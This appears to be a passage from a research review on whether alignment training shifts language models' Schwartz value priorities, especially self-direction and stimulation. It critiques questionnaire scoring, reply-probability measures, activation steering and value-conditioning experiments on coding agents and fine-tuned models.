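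The printed percentages give only an upper limit on self-direction's share. Shares within a domain add up to 100 per cent, so all values other than security together had 45 per cent of the labels in work cases before alignment and 22 per cent after. Self-direction could have had a large part of the 45 per cent and lost it, or it could have been close to zero throughout. A chart shows the exact shares of self-direction and conformity at each checkpoint.

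### Better labels or different priorities

Aligned models may cite benevolence more often partly because they apply the definitions more accurately. Benevolence is the obvious label for care within a family or between friends, but OLMo2's base model cited universalism in 47 per cent of cases about personal relationships. A model that matches definitions to cases poorly will cite benevolence too rarely, and training it to follow instructions would correct this without making it give more weight to families.

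Security in work cases may have a similar explanation. Several of the occupations, including air traffic controller, lifeguard and ambulance driver, exist to keep people safe, so security is often the obvious label.

The three checkpoints' justifications may also concern different decisions. GPT-4.1's counts suggest that the researchers sorted labels by the domain of the role the model chose. If they did, the family cases for OLMo2's base and instruct models would be different sets of stories, since family roles received 56.9 per cent of the base model's preference across the five domains, compared with 42.9 per cent of the instruct model's. The instruct model's set may contain more stories in which the family's need was clear.

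That leaning towards family could come from the order of the options. The article prints ten stories from the final benchmark that involve a family role, and the family role comes first in all ten. The prompt lists the roles in the same order, as options A and B, and the researchers do not mention swapping them. A base model that simply favoured the first option would therefore appear to favour families, and any reasons it gave would have to justify choosing a family role. *STONIC* found that aligned models are sensitive to option order too.

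The benchmark's main score also doesn't establish that the base models understood the stories. This sensitivity score compares how often a model chooses a role with a target rate, which is 1 when the role is more urgent than its rival, 0.5 when the two are equally urgent and 0 when it is less urgent. The three squared errors are added together and multiplied by 100. Shin and colleagues calculate that random choices would score 50, and they conclude that every model did worse than chance.

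The figure of 50 holds only if random choices split exactly evenly within each pair of roles. Each pair has just three stories per comparison, and three coin flips never split evenly. For a model that flips a coin, the expected error against a target *t* is

*(0.5 − t)² + 0.25 / 3*

The second term is the variance of an average of three flips. The errors for the three targets are 0.333, 0.083 and 0.333, which add up to 0.75, or a score of 75. Qwen3's base model scored 75.24, so this measure alone can't distinguish it from a model that chose at random. OLMo2's base model scored 85.63, so its choices were more consistent than coin flips, though a tendency to pick the first option would also raise the score.

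The value labels are better evidence that the base models were responding to the content, because they differ between domains more than random labels would. OLMo2's base model cited universalism in 84 per cent of cases about society and security in 55 per cent of cases about work.

### A different path in Qwen3

The Qwen3 models did not all move towards security. In work cases, security was the most common value for both the base model (36 per cent) and the version labelled supervised (42 per cent), but universalism was the most common for the instruct model (46 per cent). Universalism also overtook benevolence in cases about society, reaching 64 per cent.

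These figures can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. The checkpoint the researchers list as supervised, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is Alibaba's general chat release, not a copy saved after supervised training alone. The instruct checkpoint is an updated release from July 2025. The comparison therefore runs from a base model to a finished product and then to a later one. Model size, stories and prompt stay the same, but differences between the two finished products could reflect any change Alibaba made between releases.

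After alignment, both OLMo2 and Qwen3 relied mainly on benevolence, security and universalism to justify their choices. In the printed numbers, self-direction is not part of that change.

### A Qwen2.5 pair under pressure

Kaicheng Zhang and colleagues provide the only numbers on stimulation before and after alignment, using a different method. They ran the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B through the dilemmas described in the previous section. The scenario templates, prompts and value definitions were the same for both, and GPT-4o rated all the replies. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and leave it out of their main findings because it covers only one pair of models. They report no PVQ-40 scores for either version.

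The clearest differences came from the pressure prompt, which describes an emergency and requires a choice between two values. The table shows how much each value's relative priority changed from the plain dilemmas to the pressured ones. The last column gives the average for the ten aligned models in the main study.

| Value | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 instruct | Ten aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
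| **Stimulation** | **+0.39** | **-0.49** | **-0.32** |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | -0.96 | -0.47 |
| Conformity | -1.34 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Universalism | -1.87 | +0.07 | Charted only |
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 | Charted only |

The instruct version behaves like the other aligned models on stimulation, hedonism and conformity, while the base version shifts in the opposite direction on all three. This is the best evidence that some part of alignment makes models give less priority to excitement and more to rules in an emergency. The shifts for self-direction and security are shown in a chart. Because the ten shifts must add up to zero, the five without printed figures average -0.09 in the base model and +0.04 in the instruct model, but any one of them could be much larger.

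The table reports shifts rather than ranks, so it doesn't show which version gives stimulation the higher priority. In an invented example, the base model rises from -1.50 to -1.11, while the instruct model falls from -0.50 to -0.99. The instruct model would still score higher on stimulation, even though it moved in the wrong direction.

The base model's rise of 2.97 for power suggests that it was continuing a scene more than weighing a dilemma. The commander tells the model it is "the sole authority with the power to act". A likely continuation is a speech by someone in command, which GPT-4o would rate highly for power. The scenarios set power against benevolence and universalism, so the same speeches would also explain the large fall in universalism.

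Because the scores are centred, the rise in power also lowers the other values' scores. A centred rise of 2.97 corresponds to a raw rise of 3.3, which would lower every other value's score by 0.33. That could account for about a quarter of the fall in conformity, but not for the rise in stimulation.

GPT-4o's ratings are also less certain for the base model, because Kaicheng Zhang and colleagues checked them against human raters on replies from six aligned models. A base model's reply may go off topic or repeat part of the prompt, which makes it harder to rate as the work of a person with particular values.

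The base model already showed some of the study's other patterns before alignment. Telling it to argue for one side raised that side's value and lowered the other's, as in the instruct version. When the prompt invited criticism of a value, the base model still wrote favourably about self-direction and universalism, and unfavourably about power, achievement and hedonism. Alignment widened these differences. On these prompts, the average attitude to power fell from -0.67 to -1.35 on a scale from -2 to +2, and the average attitude to universalism rose from +0.15 to +0.58.

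A favourable attitude to self-direction in the base model suggests that current chat models' defence of self-direction does not depend entirely on alignment. It may come partly from the term's positive connotations, which a base model can learn from text.

The pair can't separate the two stages of alignment, because the researchers tested no version from between them.

### Base and instruct pairs in the survey study

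Keqing Zhang and colleagues, whose survey-based scores put stimulation first for many chat models, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They also describe a similar shift for Qwen. They used the same survey questions and scoring for both versions. Their method uses the probabilities of the permitted answers, so in principle it suits base models better than a method that depends on well-formed replies.

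In all the pairs, instruction tuning moved the model's average position and made its answers less scattered. The direction of the move depended on the model family. Llama2's answers moved in a direction well away from the human average, Llama3.1's deviated less, and Qwen's moved almost directly towards the human average. The researchers infer that the training recipe affects a model's final position more than its size does.

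This result is hard to translate into openness to change. The researchers measured the directions on a two-dimensional map that UMAP produced from the ten value scores. UMAP is designed to keep similar profiles close together, but it doesn't preserve directions, so a move towards the human average on the map doesn't correspond to a fixed change in any single value. A model could approach the human average by lowering stimulation, which is not among the three highest values for people in this study, or by raising power or conformity and leaving stimulation unchanged.

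The ten scores behind the map would settle the matter, but the article's main results do not list them for the pairs of base and aligned models. The regression coefficients would also help, because one of them estimates the effect of alignment on each value, but they are unreported.

The reduction in scatter is also ambiguous. It could mean that alignment gives a model firmer priorities. But the base model in the earlier example, which answered half its items at random, would also become less scattered if it learned to answer the question each time.

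Meta used both supervised and preference training for its Llama chat models, so the Llama pairs show only the combined effect of the two. BLOOMZ, the usual instruction-tuned version of Bloom, had only supervised training. If the researchers used BLOOMZ, the Bloom pair shows the effect of supervised training alone, but a difference between the Bloom and Llama pairs could still come from the base models or the training data.

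The study's comparisons across model generations are less suited to this question. One panel shows the answers of OpenAI's models becoming more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5. GPT-2 is a base model and GPT-5 an aligned one, but they also differ in size, training data and much else.

Keqing Zhang and colleagues' claim about reasoning has the same weakness. They report that step-by-step prompts move instruction-tuned models more directly towards the human average than base models. Their examples include an angle of 9.2 degrees for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17.3 degrees for the base version of Qwen3-8B, but these models come from different developers and are not versions of the same model.

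### Supervised and preference training side by side

The same study directly compares the two kinds of training, although in models that were already aligned. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B further, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. The table shows how much each value changed on their scale from 0 to 1.

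| Value | Llama, supervised | Llama, DPO | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-direction** | **0.632** | **0.427** | **0.524** | **0.252** |
| **Stimulation** | **1.000** | **0.750** | **0.875** | **0.625** |
| Benevolence | 0.763 | 0.528 | 0.620 | 0.253 |
| Conformity | 0.336 | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.134 |
| Security | 0.393 | 0.249 | 0.308 | 0.131 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the larger change for every value in the table, and for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and value in the full results. The pattern was similar in OLMo2, where supervised fine-tuning accounted for all of the rise in security and more than half of the rise in benevolence. The agreement is only suggestive, because the amount and content of the training data could explain the difference in either case.

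Both kinds of training changed self-direction and stimulation more than conformity or security. The figures are unsigned, so they don't show whether training raised or lowered a value. Llama's change of 1.000 in stimulation means its score went from one end of the scale to the other. The stimulation figures move in coarse steps, which suggests that the score depends on very few questions, and that would make such a large change easier to get. Self-direction scores move in finer steps, so the fact that they changed more than conformity and security is a little more informative.

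## Whether the questionnaire scores measure a stable priority

The main objection to ranking a model's values by questionnaire is that the model identifies the value an item names and gives the approved answer, which may have little to do with the advice it writes. A top rating for the PVQ's creativity portrait may only mean that the model recognised a trait people like in an assistant. Stimulation's low score could have a similar cause, since few developers want a thrill-seeking chatbot.

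The evidence supports part of this objection. Chat models identify the values in PVQ items fairly easily, and their questionnaire rankings poorly predict the replies they are likely to write. But hiding the value in the items changes the rankings less than the objection implies, and the best available test of replies is too noisy to show where self-direction and stimulation rank.

### Ratings compared with likely replies

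*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tests the objection on eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS). The researchers gave the models the PVQ-40, the 21-item PVQ and two personality questionnaires. They used the same instruction that human respondents get and presented the answer options in both orders.

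For the replies, they returned to the questions and prewritten answers of *Value Portrait*, which five of the six researchers had helped to build. In that project, models rated the answers. Here the researchers calculated how likely each model was to write each answer, word for word, in response to the question:

*score of a value = average, over questions, of the log-probability of the answers that appeal to people who hold the value*

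The questionnaires and the replies produced different rankings. Rankings from the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for rankings from the PVQ-40 and the replies. That second correlation was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B and -0.08 for Qwen3-30B. The table gives the ranks of the two openness values among the ten values, calculated from the printed scores.

| Model | Self-direction, PVQ-40 | Self-direction, replies | Stimulation, PVQ-40 | Stimulation, replies |
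|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 (tied) | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 (tied) | 8 | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 4 | 6 (tied) | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Self-direction ranks lower in the replies than on the questionnaire for seven of the eight models, and stimulation ranks higher for six. On the questionnaire, self-direction ranks above stimulation in seven models and ties with it in the eighth, but in the replies each value ranks above the other in four. Benevolence ranks above self-direction in the replies of all eight models.

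In the PVQ-40 results reconstructed from Kaicheng Zhang and colleagues, recent models scored much higher on conformity than on self-direction. In the questionnaire scores discussed here, all eight models, six of which date from 2025, score higher on self-direction. The studies tested different models, but the contrast makes it more likely that the high conformity scores came from Zhang and colleagues' instruction to judge the portraits by training guidelines.

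### Limits of the reply scores

The reply ranking is weak evidence for a different order of values. Self-direction's score depends on 11 answers to nine questions, the fewest of any value. *Value Portrait* may have assigned some of those answers to self-direction because they matched it by chance.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation in item scores depends on which value an item belongs to. On the PVQ-40, the value accounted for 53 per cent of the variation, against 23 per cent expected by chance. In the replies, it accounted for about 4 per cent, which is what chance would produce. If the value makes no detectable difference to the scores, the ranks are close to arbitrary, and arbitrary ranks among ten values average 5.5. Self-direction's average rank went from 2.3 to 5.8 and stimulation's from 7.1 to 4.9, so much of the change could be movement towards that average.

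Answer length also affects the scores. Each score adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, so longer answers score lower whatever they recommend. If the log-probabilities averaged -2, five extra tokens would lower a score by 10 points, which is more than the gap between conformity, second in GPT-OSS-20B's replies, and self-direction, eighth. When the researchers divided by length instead, the average correlation with the PVQ-40 fell from 0.31 to -0.04. Both ways of scoring support their conclusion that the questionnaire and the replies disagree, but the order of values in the replies evidently depends on the scoring.

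Some of the prewritten answers were also unlikely. The researchers had each model write ten replies to every question. For both Gemma models, all ten replies were more probable than the best prewritten answer in at least half of the cases.

Among 559 human participants, PVQ scores predicted which of these answers a person identified with, but only weakly (partial correlation 0.06). The answers therefore carry some information about values. The human and model figures can't be compared directly, because human ratings and model probabilities are different measures. But if the questionnaire predicts so little about a person's reaction to a single answer, it is unlikely to predict a model's replies in detail.

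### Items that hide the value

To test how obvious the items are, the researchers showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured that value. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by missed items and false alarms. The models average 0.70 for self-direction and 0.67 for stimulation on the PVQ-40, but only 0.06 and 0.19 on the *Value Portrait* answers. F1 tends to be low when few items qualify, which explains part of the drop, but it is plainly easier to tell what the PVQ's portraits measure.

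The researchers then rewrote all 40 portraits to show the value through behaviour. The table paraphrases the items for the two openness values.

| Value | Original portrait | Reworded portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Creative, does things in an original way | Works out their own method and thinks of options nobody has suggested |
| Self-direction | Makes their own decisions and plans freely | Would refuse a well-paid job if someone else set the schedule |
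| Self-direction | Curious, tries to understand all sorts of things | Loses an evening to reading after a passing question about bridges |
| Self-direction | Independent and self-reliant | Fixes a leaking pipe from a video instead of calling a relative |
| Stimulation | Always looks for new things to try | Takes a pottery class one month and a road trip the next |
| Stimulation | Takes risks and seeks adventure | Joins a cliff jump while others watch |
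| Stimulation | Likes surprises and an exciting life | Prefers opening an unmarked envelope to hearing what is inside |

The rewording made the models' ratings modestly less uniform within each value, as the objection predicts. The share of variation in ratings that depends on the value fell from 53 to 43 per cent overall, and in five of the eight models (*p* = 0.078). On the main personality questionnaire, the corresponding share fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and in all eight models.

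The order of the values stayed fairly stable when the portraits were reworded. Rankings from the original and reworded portraits had an average correlation of 0.72, almost the same as the correlation between the two official PVQ versions. The article does not report separate averages for the reworded self-direction and stimulation items, so either value could have moved several places despite that overall correlation.

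The effect may be modest because the ratings never depended much on obvious wording, or because the rewording did not hide the values well enough, since the models' average F1 fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The new portraits also describe more specifically human situations, such as repairing pipes or refusing a job. Chatbots don't face these situations, so low ratings for those items might reflect their circumstances rather than a low priority on independence. The checks on the new items used language models and sentence-comparison software. Testing the items on people would show whether they still measure the same values.

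### Aligned models and personas

The objection is stronger for aligned models than for base models. The researchers compared four base models with their aligned versions, scoring the probabilities of the permitted ratings. The share of variation that depends on the value rose from 42 to 61 per cent after alignment with the original portraits, but stayed at 45 per cent with the reworded ones. Alignment seems to make models respond more strongly to a value when the wording makes it obvious. All four pairs showed the same pattern, but four are too few for a firm result.

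On the questionnaires, scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness (a personality trait) rose after alignment in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the replies, they rose in seven and fell in five. Questionnaire scores could therefore exaggerate how much alignment changes a model's advice, including any change in openness measured the same way.

Ratings and replies differ even more clearly when models are given personas. The researchers told seven models that they were, for example, male, left-wing or at least 80 years old, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. Europeans aged 80 or over score 0.52 lower than average on stimulation and 0.18 lower on self-direction. With that persona, the models' PVQ-40 scores fell by 1.27 on stimulation and 0.24 on self-direction. The models got both directions right but exaggerated the drop in stimulation.

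The replies did not follow the human pattern. Self-direction rose and stimulation fell under all eight personas, including opposite ones such as young and old or left-wing and right-wing. The researchers call the shifts incoherent, but the shifts in these two values look more like a general response to being given any persona. A persona ranking, such as those of Rozen and colleagues, may therefore reflect a model's information about people's questionnaire answers without showing how the persona would change the model's advice.

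### Values that models mistake for one another

Many studies avoid self-reports by having a language model judge which values a reply expresses, so their scores depend on how well the judge recognizes values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model chose the three values that best fitted a text from a list without definitions and ranked them by fit. The main analysis covers 20 models.

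The first choice was right 68 per cent of the time, and the right value was among the three choices 89 per cent of the time. Half of the wrong answers were neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as the models' general preferences for certain labels would produce.

Models labelled 18.2 per cent of the stimulation texts as hedonism and 14.5 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation. These rates varied widely between models. Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66 per cent of stimulation texts as hedonism, while SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 per cent of hedonism texts as stimulation. The researchers' review of texts that most models got wrong suggests that signs of pleasure make models less likely to detect novelty.

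The article's text does not give a separate error rate for self-direction. Models identified benevolence most accurately, at 82 per cent, and universalism least accurately, at 48 per cent, so they missed self-direction in between 18 and 52 per cent of its texts. Multiple models also mistook achievement for self-direction, and GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 41 per cent of the achievement texts. A story about someone working towards a goal on their own can fit either value.

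Confusing stimulation with hedonism changes each value's score but not the openness total, if a study counts both as openness. Mistaking achievement for self-direction raises that total. Chetvergov and colleagues, who counted hedonism as openness, found that the models' labels overstated openness by 4.9 percentage points, putting it at about 35 per cent of texts instead of 30, and mostly understated conservation in return.

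The true difficulty is probably greater, because the researchers chose texts on which two labelling models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, already agreed. GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 20 per cent of ValueLlama's self-direction labels and 19 per cent of its stimulation labels, the two lowest rates for any value. Ye and colleagues used ValueLlama to score values in free text, so their openness scores need to be interpreted with particular care. Even in the final set, both human annotators supported the chosen label for only 61 per cent of the texts.

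The error rates above don't apply directly to GPT-4o in the conflict study, because it had the easier task of rating two named values whose definitions it was given. But they show that a judge's overall agreement with people isn't enough, since a model can be accurate on benevolence and unreliable on stimulation. The survey study is more vulnerable to such errors because it relied on models to decide which questions measured each value.

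### Openness as a concept inside a model

Another defence of value scores is based on models' internal activity. If that activity is organised as Schwartz's theory predicts, a model's answers may reflect more than the questionnaire's wording. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for this organisation in several open models, mainly Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

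They collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. For each of the ten values, the models answered the same messages under two conditions: without any instruction about values, and with an instruction to prioritise that value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value in question. The researchers then averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and subtracted one average from the other:

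*value direction = mean activation when replies express the value − mean activation when they do not*

Han and colleagues had two directions for each value, one from the unprompted replies and one from the prompted replies. They extracted what the two had in common and plotted the ten results for Qwen2.5-7B in two dimensions. After they aligned the plot with Schwartz's circle, it matched the positions of the four groups with an *R*² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also report that the ten separate values fit the circle better than random arrangements did.

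The match for the groups is moderate. If the test used one point per group, four points placed at random would average an *R*² of about a third, because rotating and resizing the plot allows some agreement by chance. Still, the result suggests that the model internally represents openness as related to hedonism and opposed to conservation.

Having such a representation doesn't mean that a model gives openness a high priority. Suppose a model expresses stimulation in 5 per cent of its replies and benevolence in 60 per cent. The subtraction would still produce a direction for each value, because it doesn't use these percentages. Power has a direction too, although models usually rank it near the bottom. Knowing how values relate to each other also doesn't show which ones a model prioritises. To measure priority, researchers would have to record how often and how strongly the model expresses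 each value without being asked to.

When Han and colleagues added the directions to Qwen2.5-7B's activations, PVQ scores for the targeted values rose by an average of 1.74 points with the unprompted directions and 2.21 with the prompted ones, across five languages. They also tested the part of each direction that the other lacked. On the questionnaire, the part found only in prompted replies raised scores by 1.62 points, against 0.47 for the part found only in unprompted replies. In free-form answers, the two had nearly equal effects (0.52 and 0.48 on a ten-point scale). Questionnaire ratings therefore seem especially sensitive to whatever a model does when told which value to express. These are averages over ten values, so they may not hold for self-direction or stimulation.

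### How far reliability answers the objection

Defenders of the questionnaires point out that models give similar scores when retested and rate different items about the same value similarly. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* cites two such studies of personality, by Lee and colleagues and by Serapio-García and colleagues. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues got nearly the same value profiles from repeated runs and argued that the profiles predicted choices in dilemmas.

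Consistency shows that the ratings aren't random, but a habit of approving of attractive traits could also make them consistent. In a simple model, a score's variation has three independent sources: real priorities (*P*), that habit (*A*) and random error (*E*).

*reliability = (P + A) / (P + A + E)*

If priorities contribute 20 per cent of the variation in scores, a tendency to give approved answers 70 per cent and error 10 per cent, reliability is 0.90. An analyst would judge the questionnaire excellent, though only a fifth of the variation reflects the priorities it is supposed to measure. Agreement between the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 could also result from approved answers, because the PVQ-21 is a shortened version of the PVQ-40.

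Some scores fail even the easier test. In Qwen2.5-7B and both GPT-OSS models, answers to the four self-direction items differed from each other more than answers to randomly chosen items would. This would happen if a model scored high on creativity and curiosity but low on independence, the split suggested earlier for Zhang and colleagues' results. The published figures don't show which items differed.

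Questionnaire scores that predict a model's choices are stronger evidence of a stable priority than scores that only repeat, as long as the predictions distinguish one model from another. The dilemma choices in Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' study were unanimous, so they could not distinguish models, and Zhang and colleagues found that self-direction rose relative to conformity when models moved from ratings to dilemmas. The ranks in the table above allow a rough test. Across the eight models, self-direction's rank on the questionnaire has a correlation of 0.66 with its rank in the replies, with tied ranks averaged. For stimulation, the correlation is -0.12. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so this is only weak evidence that the questionnaire captures differences in self-direction, and there is no evidence that it does so for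 stimulation.

### Checks for a credible rank

A claim that a model ranks self-direction or stimulation in a certain place would be much more convincing if the study met these conditions:

1. It uses several wordings, including portraits that do not name the value, and prints a score for each item. Otherwise a high rating for creativity can pass for a high rating for independence.
2. It shuffles the items and reverses the answer options. It also asks some items in separate sessions, because a model that sees its earlier answers can make later ones match.
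3. It reports the plain prompt separately from persona prompts, and both separately from prompts that mention training guidelines.
4. It repeats the test and gives a range for each rank, with ties marked. Qwen3-30B gave the top rating to every item for five values, including both openness values, so its "first place" for stimulation means only that the scale had run out.
5. It compares the ratings with what the model writes in response to realistic requests. Many of these should set self-direction or stimulation directly against benevolence, security and conformity, and people should check the scoring of each value separately.

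## Experiments that change a model's openness values and observe its behaviour

Changing how much weight a model gives to openness can change what it does. Coding agents with an openness statement in their instructions tried more methods and usually scored higher than agents with a conservation statement. Models trained to rate self-direction low gave different verdicts on personal disputes. Neither experiment tested whether a model that already ranks these values high behaves differently from one that doesn't.

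Changing a model's openness values can test whether they affect its behaviour, which a ranking can't do. Default questionnaire scores predict a model's likely replies poorly, and even a good match could come from some other difference between the models. An experimenter instead changes the value in one model and compares the results. Ordinary alignment training also changes values, but it changes much else at the same time.

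### Value statements for a coding agent

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) studied a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which wrote, ran and revised programs with little supervision. In each run, the agent improved a simple starting program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. It kept only its saved code and notes between sessions, and the researchers reloaded the same value statement for each session. They then scored the program on test cases the agent could not access.

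In the openness statement, the researchers told the agent to pursue several approaches at once, to prefer a rewrite or a different algorithm to a small adjustment, and to treat settling for "good enough" as failure. In the conservation statement, they told it to take the smallest well-verified step, to prefer proven methods to new ones, and to treat a solved problem as done ("bank it and stop").

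Other agents received a statement for self-enhancement or self-transcendence, an irrelevant text about weather and seasons, or a single sentence telling them that they had no inherent values. The experiment had 360 runs, ten for each of these six conditions on each of six tasks.

The researchers compared conditions with Cliff's delta, which pairs every run in one condition with every run in the other:

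*δ = share of pairs in which the openness run scores higher − share in which it scores lower*

Ten runs on each side make 100 pairs. A delta of +1.00 means the openness run scored higher in every pair, and +0.60 means it scored higher in 80 pairs and lower in 20, if there are no ties. The *p* values in brackets come from a separate test of the difference in average scores, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons.

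| Task for the program | Openness against conservation | Openness against "no values" |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a polygon that encloses mackerel but not sardines (ALE-Bench) | +1.00 (<0.001) | +0.60 (0.006) |
| Pack circles into a square | +0.72 (0.003) | +0.60 (0.010) |
| Match records of the same product | +0.60 (0.034) | +0.28 (0.361) |
| Play the tile game 2048 | -0.02 (0.545) | -0.10 (0.658) |
| Find formulas that fit data | +0.30 (0.254) | +0.50 (0.208) |
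| Play Tetris with only the S and Z pieces | +0.54 (0.025) | +0.38 (0.092) |
| All tasks | +0.58 (<0.001) | +0.38 (<0.001) |

The openness agents had the highest average score of all six conditions on every task except 2048. Their lead was significant on four tasks against the conservation agents, but on only two against the "no values" agents.

On the polygon task, agents averaged 571,927 with openness values, 550,220 with "no values" and 511,544 with conservation values, so nearly two thirds of the gap between openness and conservation came from conservation agents scoring below the "no values" baseline. An agent with hours of work ahead of it is likely to score lower if its instructions favour stopping early. On circle packing, most of the gap came from openness agents scoring above the baseline.

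The statements are also closer to advice on programming than to Schwartz's portraits. The openness statement combines a taste for change, which resembles stimulation, with a preference for new ideas, which resembles the creative part of self-direction. It doesn't mention independence from other people's control. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two openness values helped, or whether independence would have helped.

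### Whether the openness agents explored more

Liang and colleagues examined two tasks in detail, the polygon and circle-packing tasks. They used language models to review the code, saved versions and work logs, and to classify each session's algorithm work as exploring a new mechanism, refining an old one, or both. On both tasks, openness runs spent a larger share of their sessions exploring and adopted more methods, mostly early in the run. The reviewing models also rated the openness runs' final code as harder to maintain, on average.

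These classifications may not have been blind. The researchers told the agents to log why they chose each change and how their values influenced the choice, so a reviewer could often have worked out the condition from the log.

The finished programs are stronger evidence. On the polygon task, all ten conservation programs built shapes only from columns, while all ten openness programs used methods that can produce other shapes. The other conditions produced a mixture. On circle packing, most openness programs searched a population of candidate packings or recombined parts of them, and no conservation program did either.

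Trying more methods within a run didn't clearly make the ten final openness programs more varied. On the polygon task, they all fell into two of the researchers' four families of methods, and so did the conservation programs. The openness statement seems to have moved the agents towards a different kind of solution without clearly widening the range of solutions.

Programs from the openness condition were also longer. On the polygon task they averaged 1,771 lines of code, compared with 949 for "no values" and 395 for conservation. The five programs most similar to a given program came from the same condition 33 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent by chance. Adjusting for length reduced this to 20 per cent, so length accounts for much of the similarity within conditions.

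Agents had more room to act on a value when they could choose the algorithm. In a second version of 2048, the researchers held the search engine constant and let the agents adjust only its settings. The spread of average scores between conditions fell from 1.81 standard deviations to 0.70.

### Weaker models and reworded statements

The researchers repeated the polygon task with two cheaper Anthropic models, Sonnet and Haiku. On Sonnet, the openness condition averaged 478,869 and the conservation condition 393,062, a larger gap than on Opus. On Haiku, the two averages were close, and neither condition improved much over the 15 sessions. A preference for bold rewrites may help only a model that can write a better algorithm, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

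The wording of the openness statement also affected the results. Rewriting it as a set of rules, with phrases such as "You MUST take the bold transformation", lowered the average by 12,268 points, more than half of the original statement's lead over "no values". The average fell almost as much with a version that described rewards, and less with one that described the agent's character. All three versions were longer than the original, so length could explain some of the drop.

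The assigned values also didn't last when agents could edit them. Openness fell to 557,242 and conservation rose to 536,851, which narrowed the gap between them to a third of its original size. Most of the edited statements became specific to the task and grew to several times their original length.

### Training models to rate a value low

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used training instead of instructions to change models' values. They wrote 594 first-person descriptions of Schwartz's ten values and turned them into about 16,000 survey questions with ratings from 1 to 6. They recorded how Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B rated the descriptions. To weaken self-direction, they then trained a copy of each model to rate every self-direction description 1 and keep its original ratings for the other nine values. They did the same for each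 of the other values and trained a control copy of each model on its original ratings.

The training carried over to descriptions the models hadn't seen. Self-direction ratings fell by 1.8 points in Falcon, 2.4 in Llama and 3.0 in Qwen. In the copies trained to lower stimulation, ratings of that value fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

The researchers then tested the copies on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the main value at stake and the likely verdicts of someone who holds that value strongly or weakly. In one post, the writer refuses a friend a large loan. GPT-4o labelled this post with security, so a model that values security less should be more likely to blame the writer. Two people who checked 290 of the posts generally found the labels reasonable.

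The models had to choose between three verdicts: at fault, not at fault or neutral. The measure compares the probability (*p*) of each verdict in the trained copy with that in the control:

*probability gain = change in p(low-value verdict) − change in p(high-value verdict) + ½ × change in p(third verdict)*

Each percentage point that moves directly from the high-value verdict to the low-value one counts twice, so a gain of 25 means a shift of about 12.5 points.

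| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-direction** | 500 | +12.5 | +25.6 | +8.7 |
| **Stimulation** | 13 | +8.9 | +24.8 | +29.5 |
| Benevolence | 500 | +3.5 | +9.0 | +14.0 |
| Security | 500 | +10.6 | +12.4 | +60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | -3.6 | -2.4 | -3.0 |
| Conformity, reworded | 500 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.0 |

Lowering self-direction moved verdicts in the expected direction in all three models, and raising it moved them in the opposite direction, by 1.5, 6.5 and 11.9. Lowering stimulation produced large gains, but with only 13 posts, they are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

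Some of these gains could come from copies becoming more likely to blame the writer of any post. If people who value self-direction usually side with the writer, a copy that had become harsher on all writers would seem to value self-direction less. Nie and colleagues report each copy's results only on posts about the value they changed in it. Results for the self-direction copy on other posts would show how much of the shift is specific to self-direction.

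### Why conformity did not carry over

The training lowered conformity ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points, yet verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions, which present conformity mostly as what a person must not do (restraint, deference and obedience to rules) and self-direction as something a person pursues. They argue that a model can apply a lesson about actions to a new situation more easily than a lesson about restraint.

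Word counts fit this account. About 75 per cent of the conformity descriptions contained a constraint word such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", compared with 17 per cent of the openness descriptions. But the comparison is partly circular, because the word lists include terms taken from the values themselves. The list of constraint words includes "conform" and "conformity", and the list of action words includes "creative" and "originality".

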